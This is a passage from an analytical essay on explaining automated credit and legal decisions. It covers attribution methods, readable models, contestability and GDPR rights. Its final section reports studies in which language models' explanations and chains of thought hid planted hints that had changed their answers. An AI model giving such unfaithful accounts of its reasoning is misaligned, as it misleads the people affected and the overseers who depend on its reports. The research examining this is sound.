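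Shanklin and colleagues think an explanation can be called faithful only once someone specifies what it claims, and that the explanation's purpose can often settle this. Their view makes the disagreement problem less serious, because two methods can give different explanations without conflicting if they address different questions. It also gives regulators a role in specifying what a lender's stated reason must be about, since a rule that requires only an accurate reason leaves that choice to the lender.

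*XALIGN* (2026) compares explanation methods on a credit model, treating agreement between them as evidence and disagreement as a warning. The methods gave consistent results for the length and size of the loan but not for the applicant's age, so an analyst should be more careful about claims that involve age. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different explanation methods agree more, although two methods can agree and both be misleading.

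### When small changes alter the explanation

An explanation can also change even when the method stays the same. LIME creates random variants of the applicant's data, so running it twice on the same case can give different weights. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Using more samples reduces this variation, and an exact SHAP calculation removes it.

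Sensitivity to the applicant's data is harder to remove. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) cites a 2018 finding by Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola that slightly different inputs can produce very different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. Two applicants with nearly identical finances might then receive the same refusal but different reasons for it. Leonelli considers this an unavoidable result of describing a complex model with a simple one. But sometimes the model itself is at fault. If it treats incomes of 2,999 and 3,001 euros very differently, a faithful explanation should also change abruptly between them.

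After-the-fact explanations may be less stable for loan data, because defaults are usually much rarer than repayments. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites a study of credit scoring in which LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable as one outcome became rarer in the data.

A lender could at least tell applicants how far an explanation holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes doing this in a short attached note. In its loan example, the applicant is told that saving 100 German marks would lead to approval. From the note, the applicant also learns that this holds only if they don't open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might alter the result. The note makes the advice more useful, though it also makes the letter to the applicant longer.

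### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole class of methods can fail at a simple task: telling whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks. Its members have two properties:

- They are complete, which means that the shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline.
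- They are linear, which means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function.

Neither property requires a feature's share to reflect how the model treats similar applicants, though both sound desirable. Two models could differ only in how they turn income into points.

| Monthly income | Points in model A | Points in model B |
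|---|---|---|
| 3,000 euros (the applicant) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3,100 euros | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 4,000 euros (the baseline) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

SHAP gives income a share of −1.0 in both models because it compares the points for an income of 3,000 euros with those for 4,000. An extra 100 euros would help the applicant under model A but hurt them under model B, so nobody can tell from the share whether the extra money would help or hurt.

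The theorem generalises this example. It needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, with part of the baseline lying outside the small range of interest. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and differently elsewhere, as reasonably large neural networks are. Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the feature's share to decide whether more income helps or hurts satisfies

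$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models in which more income helps, and sensitivity is its lowest chance across all models in which more income hurts. No rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing, which scores 0.5 on each with a coin toss, or 1 and 0 if the answer is always "it helps". The same limit applies to judging whether the model reacts to a feature at all near the applicant's value, so a share of zero doesn't prove that a feature has no effect.

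A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight real datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that look only at inputs similar to the applicant's sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The experiments used small neural networks, so they don't show how often SHAP would mislead someone about the tree-based models that are common in credit scoring.

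The theorem does not rule out every reliable explanation. If the model is a plain weighted sum, like the invented lender's formula, all these methods recover its behaviour correctly. For extremely small changes, the gradient, the slope of the score at the applicant's exact position, is reliable. Another option is to run the model on many altered applications. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where a model reacts noticeably to small changes in any of ten features, provided its output cannot jump too sharply. For most scoring models, that many runs takes a modest amount of computing.

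The theorem also does not contradict SHAP's basic claim. In both example models, the applicant did get one point less for income than the baseline did, which is the kind of reason an American refusal notice needs. But the share can mislead if a lender turns it into advice such as "raise your income", so the lender should first check that advice by running the model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a separate impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Its partial solution is to explain the group as a whole. Sudjianto and Burakov do something similar with credit balance, credit limit and the share of credit in use, since any two of these determine the third.

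### When the explainer has something to lose

So far, we have assumed that the lender is trying to give a good explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Sebastian Bordt and three colleagues, examines what happens when it is not. A company that builds diagnostic software and the doctors who use it both want a good explanation because it helps them find the software's mistakes. A bank that has refused a loan, however, would rather not give the applicant information to use in a complaint.

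Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, so an outsider can't hold a bank to one. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, and can defend many combinations as reasonable. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could choose the one least likely to cause trouble without stating anything false. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations.

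An examiner with access to the model could check the bank's explanations, but Bordt and colleagues think the explanations would then be redundant, because the examiner could test the model directly for discrimination. They conclude that in such disputes, explanations of single decisions are either trivial or harmful.

That conclusion goes too far. Bordt and colleagues' advice is sound for a regulator, but an ordinary borrower cannot run the bank's model and still needs some explanation of a refusal. The bank's freedom to choose its explanation also comes partly from weak rules. A regulator could require lenders to fix the method and comparison group in advance and use them for every applicant. A bank could then no longer choose the most convenient explanation case by case, though it could still choose a convenient method to apply to everyone. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations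 are useful for finding faults in a model when everyone involved wants to find them.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterward. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. If a stand-in model agrees with the original only 90% of the time, a person who receives its explanation cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

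A stand-in can match a model's results while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, the software in the *Loomis* case, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that includes race could produce similar scores without calculating them the way COMPAS does.

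This argument is strongest against stand-in models such as LIME's. A counterfactual is a much narrower claim, and "we would have approved you at 4,800 euros" can be exactly true of a model that nobody can read. But the applicant has to trust that the lender checked it, whereas anyone who has a readable model can do the calculation themselves.

A scorecard, one of three common kinds of readable model for data in tables, adds and subtracts a few whole-number points. Rudin's example for predicting rearrest within three years adds a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, among other items, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

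A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the result. A program called CORELS produced this complete model for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
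4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A readable model isn't necessarily fair. These rules predict arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record. But a defence lawyer can see that rule and object to it, which Loomis's lawyers could not do with COMPAS.

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

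$$\text{score}=f_1(\text{income})+f_2(\text{years at address})+f_3(\text{open loans})$$

The lender's formula is the simplest case, in which every curve is a straight line. A more flexible version could let the income curve rise until income reaches 4,000 euros and then stay flat. A person can read an applicant's points for each feature off the curves. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, such as a low income combined with many loans.

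Computers can learn all three kinds from data. For rule lists, the program looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{all predictions}}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

If *λ* is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can require a lot of computing, although CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

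A readable model does not solve every problem with explanations. The invented lender's formula is fully readable, yet the main reason for refusing the applicant still shifted from income to address when the comparison changed. But someone who has the formula can make both comparisons and doesn't have to rely on the one the lender chose.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. She cites a 2018 competition in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

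Recent tests mostly support her on additive models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. They included the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, and LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The paper compared them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM scored 0.9094 and EBM 0.9080, and XGBoost was almost level with EBM. Across all 40 datasets, EBM had the best average rank.

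*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBM beat XGBoost on a collection of tasks that involve predicting a number, but still trailed other black-box models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. EBM was among the best at predicting numbers, but the ranking of methods was less predictable for classification, which includes predicting whether a borrower will default. The methods designed to keep models small took much longer to train.

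The simplest models can do much worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared XGBoost with logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much like the invented lender's. On a measure where 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716 on one dataset, but on another logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. Credit scoring seems to be one of the fields where the gap is smaller. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), combinations of decision trees have consistently beaten logistic regression in credit scoring, by a margin it calls "material but not overwhelming".

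Rudin is largely right about data in tables, but a lender may have to use a model made of curves instead of a short sum to keep the accuracy. Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a bank that handles a million applications. Rudin suggests that the law could forbid a black box for certain important decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would make companies report how well readable models perform on the same task. That seems easier to enforce, and it would provide a figure for the decision in question instead of a general argument about accuracy.

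### Equally good models that disagree

Rudin gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. Many models usually fit a limited set of past cases about equally well, and she argues that if this group of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a readable one. She presents this as an unproven theory.

Models with the same overall accuracy can give different answers about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the invented lender tests two models on 1,000 past loans, and each makes 100 mistakes. If 60 of the mistakes are the same, each model has 40 errors of its own, so they give different answers for 80 borrowers. Both are 90% accurate, so the lender can't use overall accuracy to choose between them.

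The refused applicant could be someone the models disagree about. Suppose the second model uses this formula:

score = −4 + 1.5 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 0.2 × open loans

The applicant's score would be 0.1, and the lender would approve the loan. The original model might have refused it mainly because of the applicant's short time at the address, which the second model doesn't use. An explanation could describe the original model faithfully without revealing that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

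Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression (a weighted sum) and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on a diabetes dataset. The two models performed about equally well but disagreed on 6% of their predictions. Even when they agreed about a patient, SHAP could give different reasons for their predictions. In a similar test on credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

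Readable models have this problem too, since several equally accurate scorecards may exist. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the version that makes the most sense to them. But that choice may decide the result for an applicant near the cut-off.

### Objections to readable models

Companies that charge for each prediction have little reason to sell a formula simple enough to fit on an index card. Rudin considers this the hardest obstacle to remove without a change in policy. COMPAS, for example, would be readable if its owner published it, according to its documentation. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that the public can then use freely. That could work for courts and public agencies. A private lender would probably resist publishing its scoring model, but it could still use a readable one and show it to a regulator.

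Some supposedly readable models are too large to read. In the test on 40 datasets, the average EBM had a complexity count of 3,273. Two much smaller models from the same study scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points below the leaders on average. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says the terms such models learn for pairs of features can be too irregular for a practitioner to check against expert knowledge. Koike replaced these terms with simple, smooth shapes. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms, and close to those with them.

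A model's size is less of a problem when explaining the decision for a single applicant. An additive model with 30 features and no pair terms produces 30 numbers for each person, and a lender can sort them and report the largest without any approximation. A regulator who wants to know how the model treats everyone has to study all 30 curves, which is slow but possible, though it becomes unrealistic with hundreds of pair terms.

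The most serious objection to requiring readable models concerns text and images. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, although additive models remain competitive on tabular data. Rudin's answer for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training examples. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers with those of known sparrows. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The comparisons determine the answer, but the network learns what counts as similar, and that learned standard is hard to read.

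Leonelli argues that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between a readable model and a black box, and that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. That is true of the whole language model, but an organisation may not need the model to make the decision. Leonelli proposes using it to extract facts from documents and passing them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts linked by stated probabilities. In a benefits application, the facts would include employment, income and residency. If the network shows that they don't fit together, the language model rechecks the documents. A claimant could then challenge a particular fact or link.

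This design has the same weakness as extracting facts from a CV for a simple formula. Leonelli describes the translation from ordinary language into the network's facts as its most uncertain part. If a claimant writes that they "help out at a cousin's shop", the language model has to classify that as employment or not, and the Bayesian network cannot show why the language model chose one over the other.

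## Does an explanation help a person challenge a decision?

A faithful and readable explanation may still be of little use to someone who thinks the decision was wrong. Researchers have worked mostly on recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, and much less on contestability, the ability to challenge the original decision.

### Recourse and contestability

Recourse changes the applicant's circumstances as well as the decision. If the applicant to the invented lender finds a job that pays 4,800 euros a month, the lender approves the next application, and the applicant is also more likely to repay. An applicant who instead contests the refusal claims that they would have repaid on their present income, so only the decision needs to change.

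Huang and Grote point out that the lender's incentives also differ between the two situations. Recourse is normally cooperative, because the applicant trusts the model and the lender may gain a customer. But contesting a decision is adversarial, since a revealed error can damage trust in the lender or expose it to liability.

A counterfactual can fail even as advice, because it states what would have to be different but not how to bring that about, and it usually treats the features as independent. If the applicant has to move to take the job at 4,800 euros, their time at the address drops to zero and their score is −4 + 4.8 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.4, so they are refused again. If the original refusal was a mistake, an applicant could spend a year following such advice because of the lender's error.

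### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König define a wrong decision by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose the lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. It can't see the future, so it accepts some risk and approves anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. That gives three decisions to compare, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

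$$d^*=y,\qquad d=\mathbf{1}[\,p(x)>\tau\,],\qquad \hat d=\mathbf{1}[\,\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\,]$$

The ideal decision *d\** depends on *y*, which is 1 if the applicant would repay. The decision *d* is the best one possible from the features alone. It uses the applicant's true features *x*, the true share *p(x)* of people with those features who repay, and the cut-off *τ*, here 0.8. The actual decision *d̂* uses the model's estimate *p̂* and the data on file *x̃*, both of which may be wrong.

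The paper distinguishes four kinds of error, listed here from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest.

| Error | Name in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is wrong about the person | Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid |
| The decision is wrong given the features | Epistemic contestability | 85% of people with these features repay, but the model estimates 70% |
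| A decision about a similar case is wrong | Somewhere contestability | The lender misjudges people who earn 3,100 euros, but not this applicant |
| An estimate for a similar case is wrong | Somewhere inaccuracy | The model estimates 50% for people who earn 3,100 euros when the truth is 60%, and refusal is right either way |

A lender can apply its rule correctly and still refuse someone who would have repaid. If only 75% of people with an applicant's features repay, and the rule requires a higher rate, the lender refuses all of them, including the 75% who would repay.

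Freiesleben and colleagues chose the lender's own standards because most disputes never reach a court. A lender that wants reliable borrowers has a reason to listen to someone who can show they are reliable. But the framework doesn't cover objections to the standards, such as that 80% is too strict or that the model discriminates.

### Why explanations point only to errors nearby

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could challenge a model by comparing its explanations with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues tested that idea on three methods, assuming each time that the intuition was correct.

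A counterfactual can clash with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. In the paper, a decision tree trained on the German credit data refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382 marks. A difference this small shouldn't matter, so one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the mistake may be the approval, in which case the applicant has only learned that the lender approves some loans it should refuse.

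LIME's weights can contradict intuitions about which way a feature should push the score. For the same applicant, it gave loan size a positive weight, as if asking for more money made someone a safer borrower. If LIME's simple model fits the real one closely enough, some of the real model's estimates for similar applicants must be wrong, though they may still fall on the right side of the cut-off.

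An artificial example in the paper shows both problems. It has one feature, which equals a person's true chance of repaying, and a cut-off of 50%. The model's estimate is twice the feature for values up to 0.5, then falls as the feature rises further.

| True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
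| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |

The person at 0.20 was correctly refused a loan, but could learn from a counterfactual that someone almost identical gets one. The decisions between 0.60 and 0.65 are also right, even though LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate moves the wrong way there.

The short rules that Anchors produces can conflict with the intuition that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. In the paper's example, a second decision tree refused everyone who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan for more than 31 months, but the intuition was that people with enough savings should get such loans. Ten of the 83 past applicants who matched the tree's rule had enough savings, so the tree was wrong about some of them.

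The argument about Anchors is less convincing than the other two. If the savings rule has no exceptions and the refused applicant has the savings, the refusal is wrong for that applicant and not just for a similar applicant. The paper's artificial counterexample avoids this problem by choosing a person whom the intuitive rule doesn't cover. Still, the applicant could make that argument with just the savings rule and a bank statement, so the Anchors result would add nothing. The lender would probably dispute the rule, because few rules about lending have no exceptions.

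Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A very high income can go with irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default.

Nearly every model makes some errors, so proof that a lender's model got a similar application wrong is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong. It may still be enough to make a careful lender review the refusal.

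### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think do justify a reversal. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and a lender could repeat the process with different choices. Suppose it trains 100 models and 30 of them approve the applicant. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

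$$P(\text{wrong})\ \ge\ \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

The lender has to draw the models at random and without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise, either side could search for models that support its case. So a single rival model that approves the loan, like the one in the previous section, proves little.

Disagreement among the models is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The minority can never exceed 50% of the models, so disagreement alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. All 100 models may also agree on a wrong decision. A split of 30 to 70 is a good reason for a human to review the file, but not to approve it automatically.

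Evidence that the data was wrong is much stronger. If correcting a clerk's typing error gives the applicant a passing score, the lender can hardly object without casting doubt on its own model. But some corrections don't change the decision. If both open loans belonged to someone else with the same name, removing them would raise the score only to −0.6, which still fails. The paper therefore proposes limited "what-if" access, so that people can enter corrected values and see whether the result changes.

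The remaining kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts the model never considered. The invented lender doesn't ask about savings, so it may refuse a 10,000-euro loan to an applicant who has 15,000 euros in the bank. That refusal may be right given the three features but wrong once someone looks at the savings. The paper's own example is a student accused of cheating who can produce earlier drafts of the essay.

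The paper supports this with the philosophical principle that a decision should rest on all the available evidence, and with a proof that more evidence never leads to more wrong decisions on average. The proof works only if the cut-off is 50%. For example, if 200 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying, a lender with a cut-off of 80% approves them all, and 30 default. If further evidence splits them into 100 people with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance, the lender approves the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second, of whom 75 would have repaid. Its wrong decisions rise from 30 to 80. The lender is still better off, because a cut-off of 80% implies that one default costs it as much as turning away four good customers.

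So if the lender gathers more evidence about everyone, more people may lose out. An applicant who volunteers evidence is in a better position because they can choose what to send. But the lender has no model that takes savings into account, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the savings matter enough.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three kinds of evidence when a decision is solely automated.

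| Evidence | What the applicant needs | Basis in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Models that disagree | The share of equally good models that would approve | The right to an explanation, read broadly, and the aim in recital 71 of minimising errors |
| Wrong data | The file and a way to test corrections | The aim in recital 71 of correcting inaccurate data, and a broad right to an explanation for the tests |
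| Facts the model ignored | A chance to submit them and have someone consider them | The right in Article 22 to state one's point of view |

The case for submitting new facts is strong because the text of Article 22 supports it, and the general right to a copy of one's data already helps when the data is wrong. The case for the other two items is more speculative. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure the controller actually applied, which doesn't include 100 models the lender never used. The paper concedes that training extra models would be expensive and that queries might reveal business secrets, but argues that if a company can't support a challenge, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

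### How counterfactuals can still help

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They require only that the information justify a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn the decision. Learning that 38 marks made the difference does not give an applicant grounds to overturn the decision, but it could reasonably justify a review.

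A counterfactual can also help someone work out which evidence to look for. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. The link makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. His diagnosis is the kind of overruling evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind, and he learned from the counterfactual that it mattered.

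The two papers differ most over discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues set it aside, but it is the first ground for a challenge that Huang and Grote discuss. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, that alone may entitle him to demand a review. It doesn't matter if one more year of experience would also have got him the interview, or if a program would rate the extra year as the smaller change.

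An employer that can choose which counterfactual to give is unlikely to choose the one about race. One test is also not enough, because a model might still reject an applicant if she were white or if she were a man, but invite her if she were a white man. There are three combinations to test for two protected characteristics, seven for three, and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to question the model themselves. The refused loan applicant could ask whether 11 years at the same address would have changed the decision, learn that it would have, and argue that the rule shuts out newcomers. The number of questions has to be limited because enough answers would let someone copy the model or infer other people's data. Many applicants wouldn't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also propose case workers who know the law and the model.

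Letting people query the model would be expensive. Freiesleben and colleagues want it so that people can test corrected data, while Huang and Grote want it so that people can test a suspicion. One service could do both, and the lender would no longer choose the counterfactual.

### Should the law demand a justification instead?

Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they can formally satisfy the law without helping the borrower. Weights and formulas mainly help developers improve their models. In earlier studies that Górski cites, some of them his own, lawyers who saw the output of explanation tools were unsure how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found it completely unlike the reasoning they were used to.

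Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. Intuition or bias may influence a judge, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and law. A Polish judge may also consult an expert, but can't justify a ruling just by saying the expert decided. Górski wants a bank that uses a credit score to justify its decision in the same way. Its letter to the borrower should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in an argument the borrower can answer.

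This would make it much easier to object to a refusal. The applicant could dispute a fact, a rule or a step in the argument, whereas it is hard to argue with a SHAP share of −0.8. But the letter may be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the invented lender writes, "You earn 3,000 euros a month and already have two loans, so our policy doesn't allow us to lend you more." That sounds like a proper reason, and the Consumer Credit Directive allows lenders to consider such financial circumstances. But the lender approves people with the same income and loans if they have lived at one address for 11 years. The applicant would prepare an argument about income and might never find out about the address rule, which is easier to challenge.

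Two differences weaken the comparison with judges. A higher court can overturn a judgment if the written reasons are bad, whatever the judge privately thought, but nobody routinely reviews a lender's letters. Anyone with access to a model can also rerun a case with one fact changed, which is impossible with a judge, so there is less excuse for accepting a justification of the model's decision without checking what caused it.

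Borrowers therefore need both a technical explanation and a legal justification. Despite the title of his paper, Górski reads the right to an explanation as covering both, but he opposes sending borrowers raw technical output. Each could be used to check the other if the law required the justification to cover every main factor found by testing the model, and to rely on no others. The lender in the example would then have to defend its use of the address or stop using it.

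Górski suggests that a language model could draft the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools. He warns that the model might invent facts, and he plans to support it with logical rules written by experts. Unless the justifications are linked to the tested causes of the decision, such a system would mainly make convincing letters easier to write.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

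*The explanation dialogues* tested real explanations on the kind of people who might use them in a dispute. The researchers contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser. The bank's model, a combination of many decision trees with 81.5% accuracy, had refused credit to two customers, only one of whom was a genuine risk.

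All nine experts saw a SHAP chart of the whole model. Each also saw two of three kinds of explanation for the individual refusals: SHAP shares, counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from a program called LORE. One LORE rule gave the reason for the refusal, and the other gave conditions for approval.

The researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would let customers exercise their rights. This supports Górski's complaint about explanations that nobody can use.

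The experts also gave similar answers about the correct refusal and the mistaken one. This fits the argument that these methods give little information about whether a decision was right, though nine people are too few to prove it. The study assumed that the bank was honest and gave the explanations voluntarily, so they might be even less helpful in a real dispute. No customers took part, so the study can't show what someone with money at stake would do.

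### When explanations discourage appeals

A larger experiment suggests that explanations may make people less likely to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource press release, November 2026) gives the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

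| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 after learning how the AI worked, 4.33 after learning how it reached its recommendation |

The researchers attribute the rise in trust to people feeling fairly treated. According to ResponseSource, a sense of being respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach also found that giving reasons made decisions seem fairer. Their online experiment asked 4,250 people about public decisions such as university admissions and daycare places.

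A court would probably welcome fewer appeals, but the person who lost benefits only if the ruling was right, since the explanation may have saved them the cost of a hopeless appeal. If the ruling was wrong, an explanation that discouraged them from appealing made the error less likely to be corrected. A useful explanation should therefore reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones. The average appeal rate across everyone can't show whether that happened.

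Learning how the AI worked in general reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as learning how it reached its recommendation did (0.93 points). A general description of a system contains little that would help someone judge their own case, so most of the effect seems to come from receiving an explanation at all. This gives some reason for concern, because a false but plausible explanation might discourage appeals just as much. The experiment measured what people said they would do in an imagined case, so the effect on real litigants could be smaller or larger.

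*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) separates two reasons for letting people contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. The Dublin results suggest that an explanation can make people feel respected without helping to correct errors. That feeling has some value of its own, but it would not make up for giving up a good appeal. A more informative experiment would put a mistake that readers could find into half of the rulings and compare how many people appealed those rulings with and without an explanation.

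## Can an AI system truthfully report its own reasons?

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application as text and answers "approve" or "refuse". The lender can then ask the model why it refused someone and get a clear paragraph within seconds. This is a self-explanation, an AI system's own statement of its reasons for a decision. It costs the lender almost nothing, needs no list of features, and is readable by most applicants without help. SHAP has none of these advantages when the decision is based on a covering letter.

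### How a language model produces its reasons

A language model writes its reasons the way it writes any other text, by adding a likely continuation one fragment at a time. To get reasons for a refusal, the software gives the model a text containing the application, the answer "refuse" and a request for reasons. Refusal letters usually mention income and debt, so the model is likely to mention them whether or not they decided this case. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, because the model has no information about how it made its prediction. Some of its internal calculations about the application may still carry over into the explanation, but no step checks the explanation against them.

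Many recent models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can influence the decision, because the model uses it when producing the answer. But it may leave out other things that influenced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrongly calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the mistake. The correct number must have come from a calculation that isn't in the text.

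Asking a model for its reasons can change its decision. If an applicant complains and the lender reruns the application with "explain your answer" added, the model may reach a different result, and the explanation would then apply to that result rather than the original decision.

A self-explanation can be unfaithful in two ways, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls unsound and incomplete. An unsound explanation cites something that made no difference, such as a change of job that the model ignored. An incomplete one leaves out something that made a difference, such as the applicant's short time at the address. Incomplete explanations are harder to catch because everything in them may be true.

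### Tests with planted hints

Nobody can look up a language model's true reasons to compare them with its explanation, so researchers plant a reason and check whether the explanation mentions it.

Miles Turpin and three colleagues tested this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

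In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint about the answer. Whenever the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

Newer models seem to do better, though it is hard to say by how much. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models whose weights are public and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because Young's hints were more explicit. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases in Young's. Judging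 the same texts by a different method also raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

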